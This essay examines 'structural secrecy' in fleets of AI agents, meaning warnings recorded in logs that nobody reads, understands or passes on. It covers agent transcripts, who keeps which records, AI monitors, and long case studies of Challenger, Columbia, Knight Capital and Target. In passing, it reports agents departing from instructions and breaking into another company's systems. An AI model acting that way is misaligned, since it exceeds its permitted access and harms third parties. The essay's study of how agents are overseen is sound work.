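# Structural secrecy and unread logs in operations run by AI agents

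## What structural secrecy means and what agent logs record

Structural secrecy is a term from the sociology of organizations. Diane Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) defines it as the way the structure of organizations, and of their relations with regulators, "impedes knowledge and understanding of activities in the workplace". Division of labor, hierarchy and reporting rules are enough to cause it, even if nobody intends it. Vaughan gave the idea a chapter in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 book on why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger over engineers' objections.

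The idea may have a new use because organizations now hand work to AI agents. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions with software tools over many steps. Some organizations run many agents at once, often with no person following any single one, and the software around the agents keeps a log, an automatic record of what each one did. If a company runs a thousand agents overnight, every action is on file by morning, but there may be no one at the company who knows what happened.

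Possibly nobody reads the full logs, because there may be too much in them for a person to read. *Soei* (2026), a prototype for recording how AI agents work on software projects, condensed the raw records of 45 sessions into 42,398 events, or about 940 per session. If agents ran a thousand sessions of that size in one night, they would produce about 940,000 events, and a person who spent one second on each would need more than 260 hours to read them. Other agents may log far less or far more.

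### Secrecy without a secret-keeper

Vaughan's definition covers both knowledge and understanding, which can fail separately. Knowledge fails because people in one part of a large organization cannot observe most of what people elsewhere in it do. Those at the top depend on summaries, which leave things out. Vaughan also notes that a rule guaranteeing wide distribution of information can put so much paper on each desk that much of it goes unread, an irony directly relevant to logs.

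People can receive the facts and still misunderstand them. Vaughan (2004) writes in *Theorizing disaster* that structure affected how people at NASA interpreted information as well as how it flowed. In *System Effects*, she writes that organization structure and "information dependence" kept overseers from seeing how serious a problem was. Information dependence means that overseers get their facts from the people they oversee, so they can challenge only what those people present.

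Structural secrecy differs from what Vaughan calls individual secrecy, in which someone deliberately breaks the rules to keep bad news from others. An organization can punish a manager who hides a file, but it needs a different remedy when everyone followed the procedure.

Fear of speaking up is harder to distinguish from structural secrecy. A frightened employee holds back what they know, but structural secrecy can occur even when people say everything they know, because the wrong colleagues may hear it, or the right ones may hear it in a form that means little to them. The two can overlap. Some people on the conference call before the Challenger launch had relevant information and stayed silent, which Vaughan traces to norms about rank and expertise.

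A lack of data is a different problem again, because an organization's structure can't hide information that nobody stored. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports for agents, warns that the text an agent was working from may exist only briefly and be gone by the time anyone investigates. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that the organization deploying an AI system may be unable to monitor some of the material its users supply.

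### What is in an agent's log, and who holds it

A transcript is the full record of one agent's run. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several other bodies, lists what such records can include. They can contain the instructions and messages given to the model and everything it produced, including tool calls, which are requests to take actions such as running a command or editing a file. They can also contain the results from each tool, timestamps and error codes. If the agent works in a closed test environment, the log may also include file operations and network requests.

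Depending on the model and the setup, the transcript may also contain the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This is often the most useful part for a reader in a hurry, since a stated reason is quicker to understand than forty commands. However, the chain of thought may leave out some of what drives the action.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that agents should also record permission checks, uses of credentials and changes to their stored memory. It reports that most agents write their logs to a simple file that other software can overwrite and that is less protected than an operating system's own logs.

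A transcript covers only what passes through the agent's own framework. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which describes a tool for tracking processes and files, notes that an agent may write and run a script whose effects never appear in the application's trace. The operating system can record those effects. But according to *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), system-level tools capture what the machine did, application-level tools capture what the agent was trying to do, and neither kind can connect the two. For example, the application log might show a successful "execute script" entry where the system log shows a process writing to a file. A reader can't judge from either entry alone whether the action served the task.

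The records also have different keepers. Suppose an agent downloads a dataset from a public website. That one event can leave four traces.

| Record | Usual keeper | Trace of the download | What the keeper cannot see in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The team that runs the agent | The tool call, its result and perhaps the reasoning | Effects outside the agent's own tools |
| Log of model calls | The company that supplies the model | The text sent to the model and its reply | The agent's tools and the machine it runs on |
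| System log | The team that runs the machines | A process that opened a connection and wrote a file | The instruction behind the action |
| Website's log | The website's owner | A request from some address | Which agent sent it, and for whom |

One company sometimes holds the first three records, though often in different departments, but the fourth is almost always elsewhere. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) calls the result an observability gap. An outside body investigating an agent can watch its behavior but cannot see its model calls or the account behind them, while the model's supplier sees the calls but not the agent's tools. Neither can link the agent to an account from its own observations.

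Engineers are working on ways to link the two levels. Zheng and colleagues matched them by timing, by which process started which, and by shared text such as file names, and then had a second AI model read the merged trace. The slowdown averaged about 3 percent. The merged trace was still long, with 3,153 events from six agents working together on one software project. A year later, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported in *AgentLoupe* that this kind of matching fails when an effect appears hours later in a program outside the agent's own chain of processes. To fix this, they label the files and connections an agent touches, so that delayed effects can still be traced to the agent. The method worked in two case studies, with a slowdown of up to 8 percent, but they have not yet measured how often the labels are wrong or missing.

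These tools join records on machines that one organization controls. Joining records across organizations also requires an agreement to share them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns developers to build the logging, deployers to configure it and set up alerts, and operators of the software that coordinates several agents to keep the trail coherent across agents and organizations.

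There are good reasons to let few people read agent logs. In the *Soei* sessions, 1,326 raw records contained strings that looked like passwords or access keys, because agents had repeated secrets in their own messages and passed them into commands. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) rejects the assumption that more logging is always better, since detailed traces can expose users and workers, and recommends limiting access by role and purpose. Such limits are sensible, but they also divide labor in the way Vaughan described. The paper insists that people who need to question an action should be able to reach the evidence, and warns that a visible record of actions can become a substitute for responsibility when no forum can question the organization that produced it.

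### The path from record to action

A warning has to go through five steps before it changes anything. A system or a person must record it. Someone must read it and then understand it. It must then reach a person with the authority to stop or change the operation (escalation). Finally, that person must act on it.

An invented case shows how a warning can stop at each of these stages. A wholesaler has a thousand agents check supplier invoices. One agent finds an invoice with no tax figure, copies in last month's, and writes in its chain of thought that the number is a guess. The software stores that sentence, so the warning is on record. A monitor, a program that searches transcripts for signs of trouble, sends an alert, and a reviewer in accounts reads it on Tuesday. She sees a guess worth 40 euros and closes the alert as minor. She has read the warning but not understood it, because she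 doesn't know that sixty other agents made the same guess that night. Their alerts went to five other reviewers. If she had known, she would still have needed to reach the finance director, the only person who can halt the agents. Even then, the director might have let them run until the quarter closed on Friday.

Structural secrecy operates in the middle of this path, where people read, understand and escalate what was recorded. If the software had never stored the agent's sentence, the company would lack the data. If a director knows the whole story and lets the agents run, that is a decision, perhaps a bad one, and secrecy doesn't explain it. Outsiders can easily mistake structural secrecy for such a decision. Vaughan places the failure of NASA's managers earlier than the decision to go ahead, in how they interpreted the facts, though from outside they seemed to have known the danger.

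Each stopping point also needs its own fix. The wholesaler needed someone who could see all sixty-one alerts together. More logging or a faster reviewer would not have helped.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often anyone reads the logs of commercial agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 leading agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. Digital Commerce 360 (2026), a trade publication, quotes its finding that for many agents sold to businesses, it is unclear from public information whether "monitoring for individual executions exists". This is weak evidence that monitoring is absent, because a company may watch every run closely and publish nothing about it.

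AI may also change reading more than any other step. Dubois and colleagues call it impractical for people to read every transcript in a large collection, and recommend that they read a sample and use automated scanners for the rest. A monitor built on an AI model can in principle read all of them, at any hour, and compare the sixty-one alerts that no reviewer saw together. This is a serious reason to doubt that Vaughan's idea fits agent fleets at all, because much of her argument rests on how little one person can take in. An organization could even let the monitor pause an agent without asking anyone, which would remove the escalation step but halt harmless work whenever the monitor errs. It is less certain that a monitor would interpret the transcripts correctly. Dubois and colleagues report that current scanners show promise on some signals, such as explicit signs of cheating, but that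 their performance varies with context and they work best with human oversight.

### Who has applied the idea to AI

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, name structural secrecy as one of four mechanisms by which AI laboratories may drift toward disaster. The others are production pressure, false assurance from past success, and the erosion of independent oversight. They draw the four from research on organizational failure and illustrate them with Challenger, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. They then look for them at the companies that build the most advanced AI.

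Barkett and colleagues' evidence on structural secrecy concerns people. Safety teams, product teams and leadership have different incentives and information, so a safety researcher's concern may never influence a decision to release a model. Staff may also document the findings of adversarial tests without the authority to change the outcome. Barkett and colleagues point to researchers who left AI companies and said publicly that products had taken priority over safety. They concede that "consistency is not proof", because the same departures and revisions of safety policies would also fit organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest checking whether policy revisions follow new safety information, which would indicate learning, or moves by competitors, which would indicate drift. Nobody has yet run that test at scale. The three historical cases cannot replace it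 because all three ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often such drift ends harmlessly.

Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) start from incidents instead. In *Deviant Machines*, they coded 18 documented cases from 2026 in which AI agents departed from rules or instructions, and compared them with 11 families of theory, mostly from criminology. Research on organizational deviance and safety was among the three families that best matched the cases. One matching case comes from OpenAI, where an internal team noticed troubling agent behavior in late May and escalated it but got no adequate response. Weeks later, agents broke into another company's systems.

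Lemieux and Abouzeid call this a structural correspondence, meaning that the events have the shape the theory describes. They distinguish this from causal support, which would need evidence against rival explanations. Vaughan's better-known idea is the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept repeated anomalies as normal. Lemieux and Abouzeid leave even that as a hypothesis, because one episode per organization cannot show repeated acceptance. They cite Vaughan but do not use the term structural secrecy. Their sample also contains only departures that somebody noticed and then disclosed, a weakness that matters for any study of logs. The organization that runs the agent, they write, "also controls the record, the labels, and the timing".

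So neither paper shows that structural secrecy operates on agent logs. Barkett and colleagues apply the term to human teams, and logs differ from memos in ways that could make a warning either easier or harder to miss. Anyone with access can search a log in seconds, which no NASA administrator could do with a stack of engineering charts. But an engineer who writes a memo may follow up when nobody reads it, and a log has no such author. Extending Vaughan's idea to logs therefore requires cases in which the warning was recorded before the harm and investigators can establish who had opened it, what they took it to mean and whom they told.

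## Challenger and Columbia: warnings on file that did not reach or move those in charge

The Challenger accident meets those conditions unusually well. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. President Reagan appointed a commission, known as the Rogers Commission, that could demand NASA's documents and question its staff. It traced warnings about the failed part back to 1977 (Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, 1986). NASA staff signed and dated so many documents that one can often identify the person a warning stopped with.

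### The seal and its record

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was built from stacked steel segments, with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, to seal each joint. Putty kept the burning gas away from the rings. At ignition, pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap and seal it within a fraction of a second. But the same pressure bent the metal and widened the gap, after which the backup ring might not seal either. Cold made a good seal less likely because cold rubber is stiff and springs back slowly. After flights, engineers sometimes found erosion, where hot gas had eaten into a ring, or blow-by, where gas had got past it. On January 28 the seal in one joint of the right booster failed.

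In a 1977 test, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, filled a case with water under pressure and found that the joint opened by up to 52 thousandths of an inch. Their analysis had predicted that it would close. Thiokol reported the result to the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA center in Alabama that managed the boosters, but did not expect it to cause significant trouble. Marshall's own engineers did, and one of them, Leon Ray, wrote that October that "no change" to the design was unacceptable. He drafted two more memos, which his branch chief signed and sent to his superiors in 1978 and 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to them, and Thiokol apparently never got copies.

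Damage in flight began with the second mission, in November 1981, when gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inch. This was the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring from a joint between segments, yet Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system or raise it at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that it could not rely on the backup ring and moved the joint from category 1R (R for redundant) to category 1, in which a single failure could destroy the shuttle.

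That change should have altered how everyone read later damage reports, but it mostly didn't. A Thiokol engineer who had written the case for continuing to fly told investigators, "I thought it was already 1R." The Commission found that Marshall's problem reports still carried the old category in March 1986, five weeks after the accident.

Meanwhile the damage became more frequent. Technicians checked each joint for leaks by blowing air into it, and from early 1984 they used a higher pressure, which could blow holes in the putty. The joints between segments had shown one problem in the first nine flights, but after the change they had problems on more than half the flights. In the nozzle joint, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent to 56 and then 88 percent as the pressure went up. Engineers at both organizations knew about the holes but kept the higher pressure because it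 showed that the ring was in place.

### How the reports shrank on the way up

NASA had a procedure, the Flight Readiness Review, for bringing such facts to senior managers. Contractors (Level IV) certified their hardware to project managers at the NASA centers (Level III), who reported to the shuttle program manager at the Johnson Space Center in Houston (Level II), who reported to the associate administrator at headquarters (Level I). In 1986 Arnold Aldrich held the Level II post and Jesse Moore the Level I post. Vaughan writes that engineers brought thick packages of charts to the lowest-level review and argued for a day, while the top review got two pages and ten minutes.

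The Rogers Commission documented one case of this closely. In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its booster joints at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest launch until then. Gas got past primary rings in both boosters, and for the first time heat reached a backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, sent an urgent message asking for a recap of every such incident. Thiokol's analysis became an 18-page briefing for Marshall's review, which listed low temperature as a factor that made such leaks more likely. The Level I review on February 21 received a single page, which left out temperature and called the risk acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy," although Marshall had officially given up that redundancy two years earlier.

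Worse damage came to light in June 1985, when Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inch, though a recent forecast had put the maximum at 0.070. The backup ring had also eroded somewhat, but it held. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal status for problems serious enough to justify stopping a launch, and then waived it for six flights in a row. Officials at the July Level I review heard about the failed ring and the proposed fix, raising the leak-check pressure, but not about the constraint. NASA's problem-reporting rules required project offices to tell Level II about launch constraints, and the Commission found that Marshall had not done so.

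In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close out problems that had been open for a long time, and Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem although its engineers were still looking for a fix. Rogers asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why, and he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." On January 23, 1986, five days before the launch, staff marked the problem closed in Marshall's tracking system. Mulloy testified that this was an error, and that because of it nobody raised the constraint in Challenger's readiness review. The dates fit this explanation poorly, because the Level I review took place on January 15, eight days before the closure, when the file recorded only that Thiokol's request had arrived. The Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in several inches of paper from the reviews for that flight.

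NASA also employed people to catch such problems. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the hardware that the quality staff checked. Kennedy Space Center had a similar arrangement. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety overall and had a staff of 20, but only two of them worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of the time and the other for a tenth.

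In 1983 Level II had also cut back what the centers had to report to it, to streamline the system. Marshall still sent a monthly list of open problems to many recipients, but the Commission found that Johnson received only one copy, which went to an engineer in the flight control division. The list did not go to Aldrich's office or Johnson's safety directorate, whose job was to look across the whole program.

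### The teleconference of January 27

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida might be about 26 degrees at launch. They asked for a call with NASA, and the first one began at 5:45 p.m. Eastern. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only "some questions and issues" on the same call. Lovingood suggested alerting Aldrich. Reinartz confirmed to the Rogers Commission that he had decided not to.

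A second call at 8:45 p.m. connected 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53 degrees. Mulloy disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by it but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Thiokol then asked to leave the line for five minutes and stayed off for about thirty.

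During the break Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, two of the engineers who knew the seals best, argued against launching until they saw they weren't getting through. Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation. Lund later described how the burden of proof had shifted during the evening: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." When the call resumed, a Thiokol manager read out the case for launching, and nobody spoke when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed.

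At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich to tell him that the booster recovery ships were struggling in heavy seas. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later explained to the Commission that the seals were "clearly a Level III issue that had been resolved". At 5 a.m. the two men gave a short account to William Lucas, the director of Marshall, who saw Thiokol's signed fax and thought the matter settled. Lucas wasn't in the chain that decided on launches. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the director of Kennedy all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection.

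### How information lost its force

Vaughan's account of structural secrecy helps to explain why people who mostly followed procedure produced this result. Several mechanisms contributed.

Specialization was one reason the warnings did not reach or move those in charge. Thiokol's engineers divided up the charts for the evening call to save time, and nobody looked over the whole set before it began. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) recounts that some people wrote the final recommendation without having seen the data. As a result, the charts proposed a limit of 53 degrees but included tests in which rings had sealed at 30 degrees and a flight with blow-by at 75, and Marshall's managers noticed the inconsistency. Specialization had a similar effect higher up. Headquarters and Marshall reviewed the seals in the summer of 1985 without Aldrich's office, and Aldrich complained to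 the Commission that the information had bypassed him in both directions.

A summary can mislead superiors even when it is accurate. Marshall's 18 pages and the single page for Level I both concluded that the condition was acceptable, so comparing their conclusions would have revealed nothing wrong. But Vaughan writes that contradictory data and ambiguity had disappeared by the top review. An executive could agree or disagree with the page but had no way to judge how firmly its conclusion was supported.

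The volume and language of the paperwork also obscured warnings. The shuttle had 60,000 component parts, and more than 700 of them shared the boosters' failure category. A booster manager told Vaughan, "We were just getting buried under all this stuff." "Catastrophe" was an official label for the effect of a failure, so people at NASA had stopped reacting to the word. Vaughan uses this to explain why a July 1985 memo by Boisjoly, which warned of a catastrophe, alarmed the Commission more than it had alarmed its first readers. Her explanation doesn't account for the rest of the memo, in which Boisjoly also used phrases not found in any tracking system, writing of "loss of human life" and of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight.

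People also took one another's signatures as evidence that the work behind them had been done. The Thiokol fax reassured Lucas. A headquarters official told the Commission that he relied on a committee's 1980 review when he signed the 1983 waiver that let the shuttle fly without a dependable backup ring. External safety regulators relied on NASA's engineers in a similar way. Vaughan adds that engineers were reassured by having followed every procedure, which may be why so few went outside the procedures when they were worried.

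The last mechanism is that the warnings rarely looked like warnings when they arrived. Vaughan calls a signal mixed if good news followed the bad. Engineers would find a damaged ring, identify a cause as small as a piece of lint, correct it and then see several clean flights. A weak signal is hard to interpret, or seems to come from something unlikely to happen again. She puts the cold launch of January 1985 in this group because it followed three nights at around 20 degrees, which few people expected again in Florida. A routine signal has occurred so often that it no longer alarms anyone. By mid-1985 erosion was occurring on every flight, and engineers took it as a sign that they understood the joint.

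This is persuasive for the early flights and less so for 1985. After the cold launch, Thiokol ran bench tests to measure how quickly a squeezed ring springs back. At 100 degrees the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75 it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 it had not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. A booster joint has well under a second to seal. Thiokol sent these results to Marshall in August 1985, so calling the evidence about cold "weak" understates it. "Mixed" may be fairer, because the bench test lacked the gas pressure that helps to seat a ring, and other tests under pressure had gone well at 30 degrees. The nozzle ring that lost 0.171 inch was not routine either, and Mulloy called it "a new and significant event". Engineers tolerated the damage because they believed they could explain it. They decided that an earlier leak check had used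 too low a pressure to reveal a badly seated ring, and that a higher pressure would prevent a repeat.

### Did the warning fail to arrive?

The record of who knew what supports only part of the account of Challenger often given in popular summaries, in which information never reached anyone who could act. A US government patient-safety website, for instance, describes *The Challenger Launch Decision* as a book about knowledge dispersed into silos, a problem made worse by secrecy within them, and about a culture that explained away unwelcome results. Readers tend to remember the part about silos.

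| Warning | Marshall's managers | Program manager in Houston | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of damaged rings | Knew it in detail | Saw brief notes in readiness reviews | Received a detailed briefing in August 1985 |
| Cold makes blow-by more likely | Heard it in February 1985 | Did not know | Moore did not know |
| Launch constraint of July 1985 | Imposed and waived it | Did not know | Moore did not know |
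| Thiokol's objection of January 27 | Heard it | Did not know | Moore did not know |

Marshall's managers had nearly all the information and the authority to act on it. Mulloy testified that he had "ultimate responsibility for the launch readiness" of the boosters. Headquarters also knew about the problem. One of its engineers was in Utah when Thiokol found the burned nozzle ring, and a memo about it reached a senior official three days later. On August 19, 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on every known case of erosion. They concluded that it was safe to keep flying if each joint passed a leak check at the higher pressure, although that check was blowing holes in the putty. The Rogers Commission found the history in that briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. Nobody hid the facts in the briefing, but the people who knew the joint best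 presented them with a reassuring interpretation.

The lower rows of the table show a real failure of access, which seems to have followed from the failure of meaning. Mulloy thought the O-ring question was closed, so he didn't telephone Aldrich about it. Aldrich offered the same explanation, telling the Commission that Marshall's people must have "believed that the concern was not of a significance" that required passing it on. A rule to report serious problems works only if someone recognizes a problem as serious. Vaughan's claim is therefore as much about meaning as about access, and a wider distribution list might not have saved Challenger.

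It is less clear how senior officials would have responded to the news. The launch director said he would not have launched below 53 degrees had he known of that limit, and Lucas said he would have objected had he known how many engineers were opposed, but both said this after the accident. People who had not spent years finding explanations for the erosion might well have been more alarmed by it. Hardy's refusal to overrule a contractor suggests that a plain "no" from Thiokol would have stopped the launch.

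NASA's records also held a warning that nobody had read, because nobody had put the data together. On the night of the call, managers compared only the flights with damaged rings, and these were spread across the whole range of temperatures. The Commission added the undamaged flights. All four launches with joints at 63 degrees or below had shown heat damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the twenty at 66 or above. Marshall's head of quality assurance told the Commission that, once someone assembles it properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you." If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, since investigators picked temperature from many possible causes after a cold-weather accident.

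### Mistake or misconduct

The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed decision process and came close to blaming people. It was troubled by an apparent tendency at Marshall to contain serious problems instead of passing them on, and it concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view was that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and had failed to tell senior officials. The press went further and portrayed the managers as having knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. The Commission was more careful, writing, for example, that Moore was "obviously misled" but not intentionally deceived.

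Vaughan at first believed the harsher version, since she was looking for a case of organizational misconduct to add to a book. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls reading an exchange between a commissioner and a NASA manager and realizing that the commissioner did not understand the manager's language. She had access to more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents at the National Archives, along with about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Most of those interviewees never testified in public. She also used the Freedom of Information Act to get the risk assessments for every shuttle launch, and interviewed many of the participants herself, some repeatedly.

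Vaughan concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct". The phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked the commissioners, was standard wording in the charts for other shuttle parts, under a procedure NASA wrote down before the first flight. At NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception to a constraint after an extra review, though commissioners had taken waiving a constraint to mean ignoring it. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had recommended flying with eroded rings on earlier missions. Even Ray, whose 1977 memo looks prophetic, later helped carry out the changes it listed, and before the teleconference he agreed that the boosters were an acceptable risk.

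She also thinks that the Commission suffered from structural secrecy of its own. It had only three months, and staff investigators did the interviews and then briefed the commissioners, so information lost its context. Of the fifteen working engineers who had taken part in the teleconference, the Commission called the seven who had opposed the launch and none of those in favor, so the public saw a simpler argument than the one that took place. Boisjoly's testimony complicates her account, because he told the Commission that no engineer in the Utah room ever made a positive statement for launching, and that some had said only afterward that they would support it.

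The strongest support for Vaughan's reading is what participants could not see that night. While Thiokol's managers were off the line, people at the other two sites expected them to cancel the launch, and according to Vaughan the top decision maker at Marshall was listing whom to call to stop it. A manager determined to launch no matter what would hardly have been making that list. The engineers in Utah did not know they had this support. When the line reopened and nobody spoke, the listeners in Alabama and Florida took the silence for agreement.

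Vaughan's claim that the managers followed every launch decision rule is harder to accept in full. Marshall did not meet a written requirement to tell Level II about launch constraints. The Commission found neither the constraint nor its waivers in any readiness briefing, so if the constraint existed to guarantee an extra review, reviewers above Marshall could not carry it out. That is a problem even if the requirement is treated as a rule about reporting problems, separate from the rules for deciding on a launch. The breach could have been an honest mistake, but it does mean that the procedures were in worse shape than Vaughan allows.

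There is also a moral objection. When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the participants, Boisjoly told her, "You make us sound like puppets." If structure explains everything, it is hard to say what Mulloy or Mason should have done differently, but surely they should have done something differently, given that two experts were pleading with their managers to wait. Vaughan's finding is about why the managers believed the launch was safe enough. It doesn't settle whether they had a duty to doubt that belief once people who knew the seals better doubted it.

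If misconduct caused the Challenger accident, NASA could reduce the risk of another by removing the responsible managers and tightening its rules. Vaughan argued in 1996 that new people in the same positions would face the same pressures, and she predicted another accident.

### Columbia, 2003

In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan dates the start of the failure to 81.7 seconds after Columbia's launch, when a large piece of foam insulation broke off and struck the left wing. The shuttle stayed in orbit for about two weeks and broke apart during re-entry on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam strikes had become what Vaughan calls a routine signal. They had happened on earlier flights without disaster, and by 2003 managers regarded them mainly as a repair job between missions.

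This time engineers noticed the strike on launch film within a day, but no camera had shown where it hit clearly enough to judge the damage. They wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified three separate requests for these images.

Bob Page, who led the group that studied the launch film, made the first request for images. He asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy who knew how to arrange them through the military, and Hale began making inquiries with the Defense Department. Bob White, a manager at the main shuttle contractor, made another request to Lambert Austin, a senior manager at Johnson, who also contacted the military to ask what such a request would involve. On January 22 Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, learned of these inquiries and tried to find out who had a formal requirement for the images.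 Nobody she asked claimed one, but she had not asked the engineers who were assessing the damage before she had the effort stopped.

Those engineers had made the remaining request. Rodney Rocha, a leader of their team, e-mailed it to a manager in Johnson's engineering directorate, his own department but outside the chain of command for the flight. The answer was no. Rocha wrote an e-mail saying the refusal was wrong and bordered on irresponsible. He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it.

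All three requests reached someone who understood the words, and two reached the military. They failed because the person with authority could not connect them to the engineers who needed the pictures, and the engineers did not know why she had refused. Managers also wanted proof that the images were necessary, which the engineers could not produce without the images. Anyone who must show that a record contains something important before being allowed the time to read it faces the same problem.

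The board wrote that NASA's management practices "were as much a cause of the accident as the foam", as quoted by the Center for Public Integrity. Chapter 8 of the board's report compares the two disasters and attributes both to the failure of NASA's organizational system. It traces decisions about budgets and policy in the White House, Congress and NASA's leadership down through the shuttle program's structure, culture and safety offices to the choices managers made during each flight. The organizational causes the board listed also include compromises made to get the shuttle approved, years of tight resources, and the habit of treating an experimental vehicle as an operational one, according to the Space.com article *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

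*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan largely wrote Chapter 8, so the chapter's official status does not make it independent confirmation of her theory. The Columbia accident is stronger evidence. Few of the top NASA administrators from the time of Challenger were still in their posts by 1996, yet in 2003 different managers, dealing with a different part of the shuttle, again turned away engineers who were worried about damage they could not yet prove.

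## Knight Capital and Target: automatic warnings ignored before AI agents

People wrote most of the warnings about the shuttle, and some of those people, like Boisjoly, kept pressing when nobody responded. At the brokerage firm Knight Capital in 2012 and the retailer Target in 2013, software produced the warnings, and it could only send more of the same when nobody responded. Neither case involved AI agents, but both show what could already go wrong with ordinary automation, which makes it easier to judge which problems agents add.

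### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest official account of its accident is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program named SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. SMARS still contained an old feature, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used a running count of shares traded to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which no longer had a way to stop sending orders.

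In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would open on August 1. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed it in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check, though other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code.

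At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, while SMARS was processing pre-market orders, another Knight system began sending automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". By the time the market opened at 9:30, it had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff. The SEC found that Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and that staff generally did not review them when they came in. The warning was on record almost an hour and a half before the losses began, but it was not taken past the second step from record to action because nobody had the job of reading it.

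Someone who read the emails might not have understood them. "Power Peg disabled" could even have sounded reassuring, since Knight had stopped using the feature nine years earlier. The reader would have had to wonder why a retired feature was producing errors, and then connect the errors with that week's installation. The SEC concluded that a procedure for feeding these emails into Knight's monitoring "could have prevented" the accident. "Could" seems right, because someone would still have had to work out what the emails meant.

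After the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders that customers no longer needed. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it had not meant to sell. Unwinding these positions cost Knight more than $460 million.

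Knight's staff did notice this second set of signs. Senior people saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them. Engineers then tried going back to the last working version by removing the new code from the seven good servers, but this activated Power Peg on those servers too.

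Reading the emails more carefully would not have helped much by that stage. Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and no automatic control stopped its order router, SMARS, when the firm exceeded its limits. Knight already had an automatic cut-off for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

Knight had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data for live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not broadly examine whether other systems could send bad orders. In later compliance reviews, it never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. This resembles the division of labor in Vaughan's account, in which each group deals with its own part and nobody examines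 the whole. However, the SEC did not identify who received the 97 emails or what their jobs were. Its order therefore doesn't establish that the firm's structure kept the recipients from understanding the warnings, and they may just have had too much email.

### Target, 2013

Target's warning got further within the company than Knight Capital's did. Intruders entered Target's network with a supplier's stolen credentials and put malicious software on its cash registers to copy customers' card data. They stole about 40 million card records, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers.

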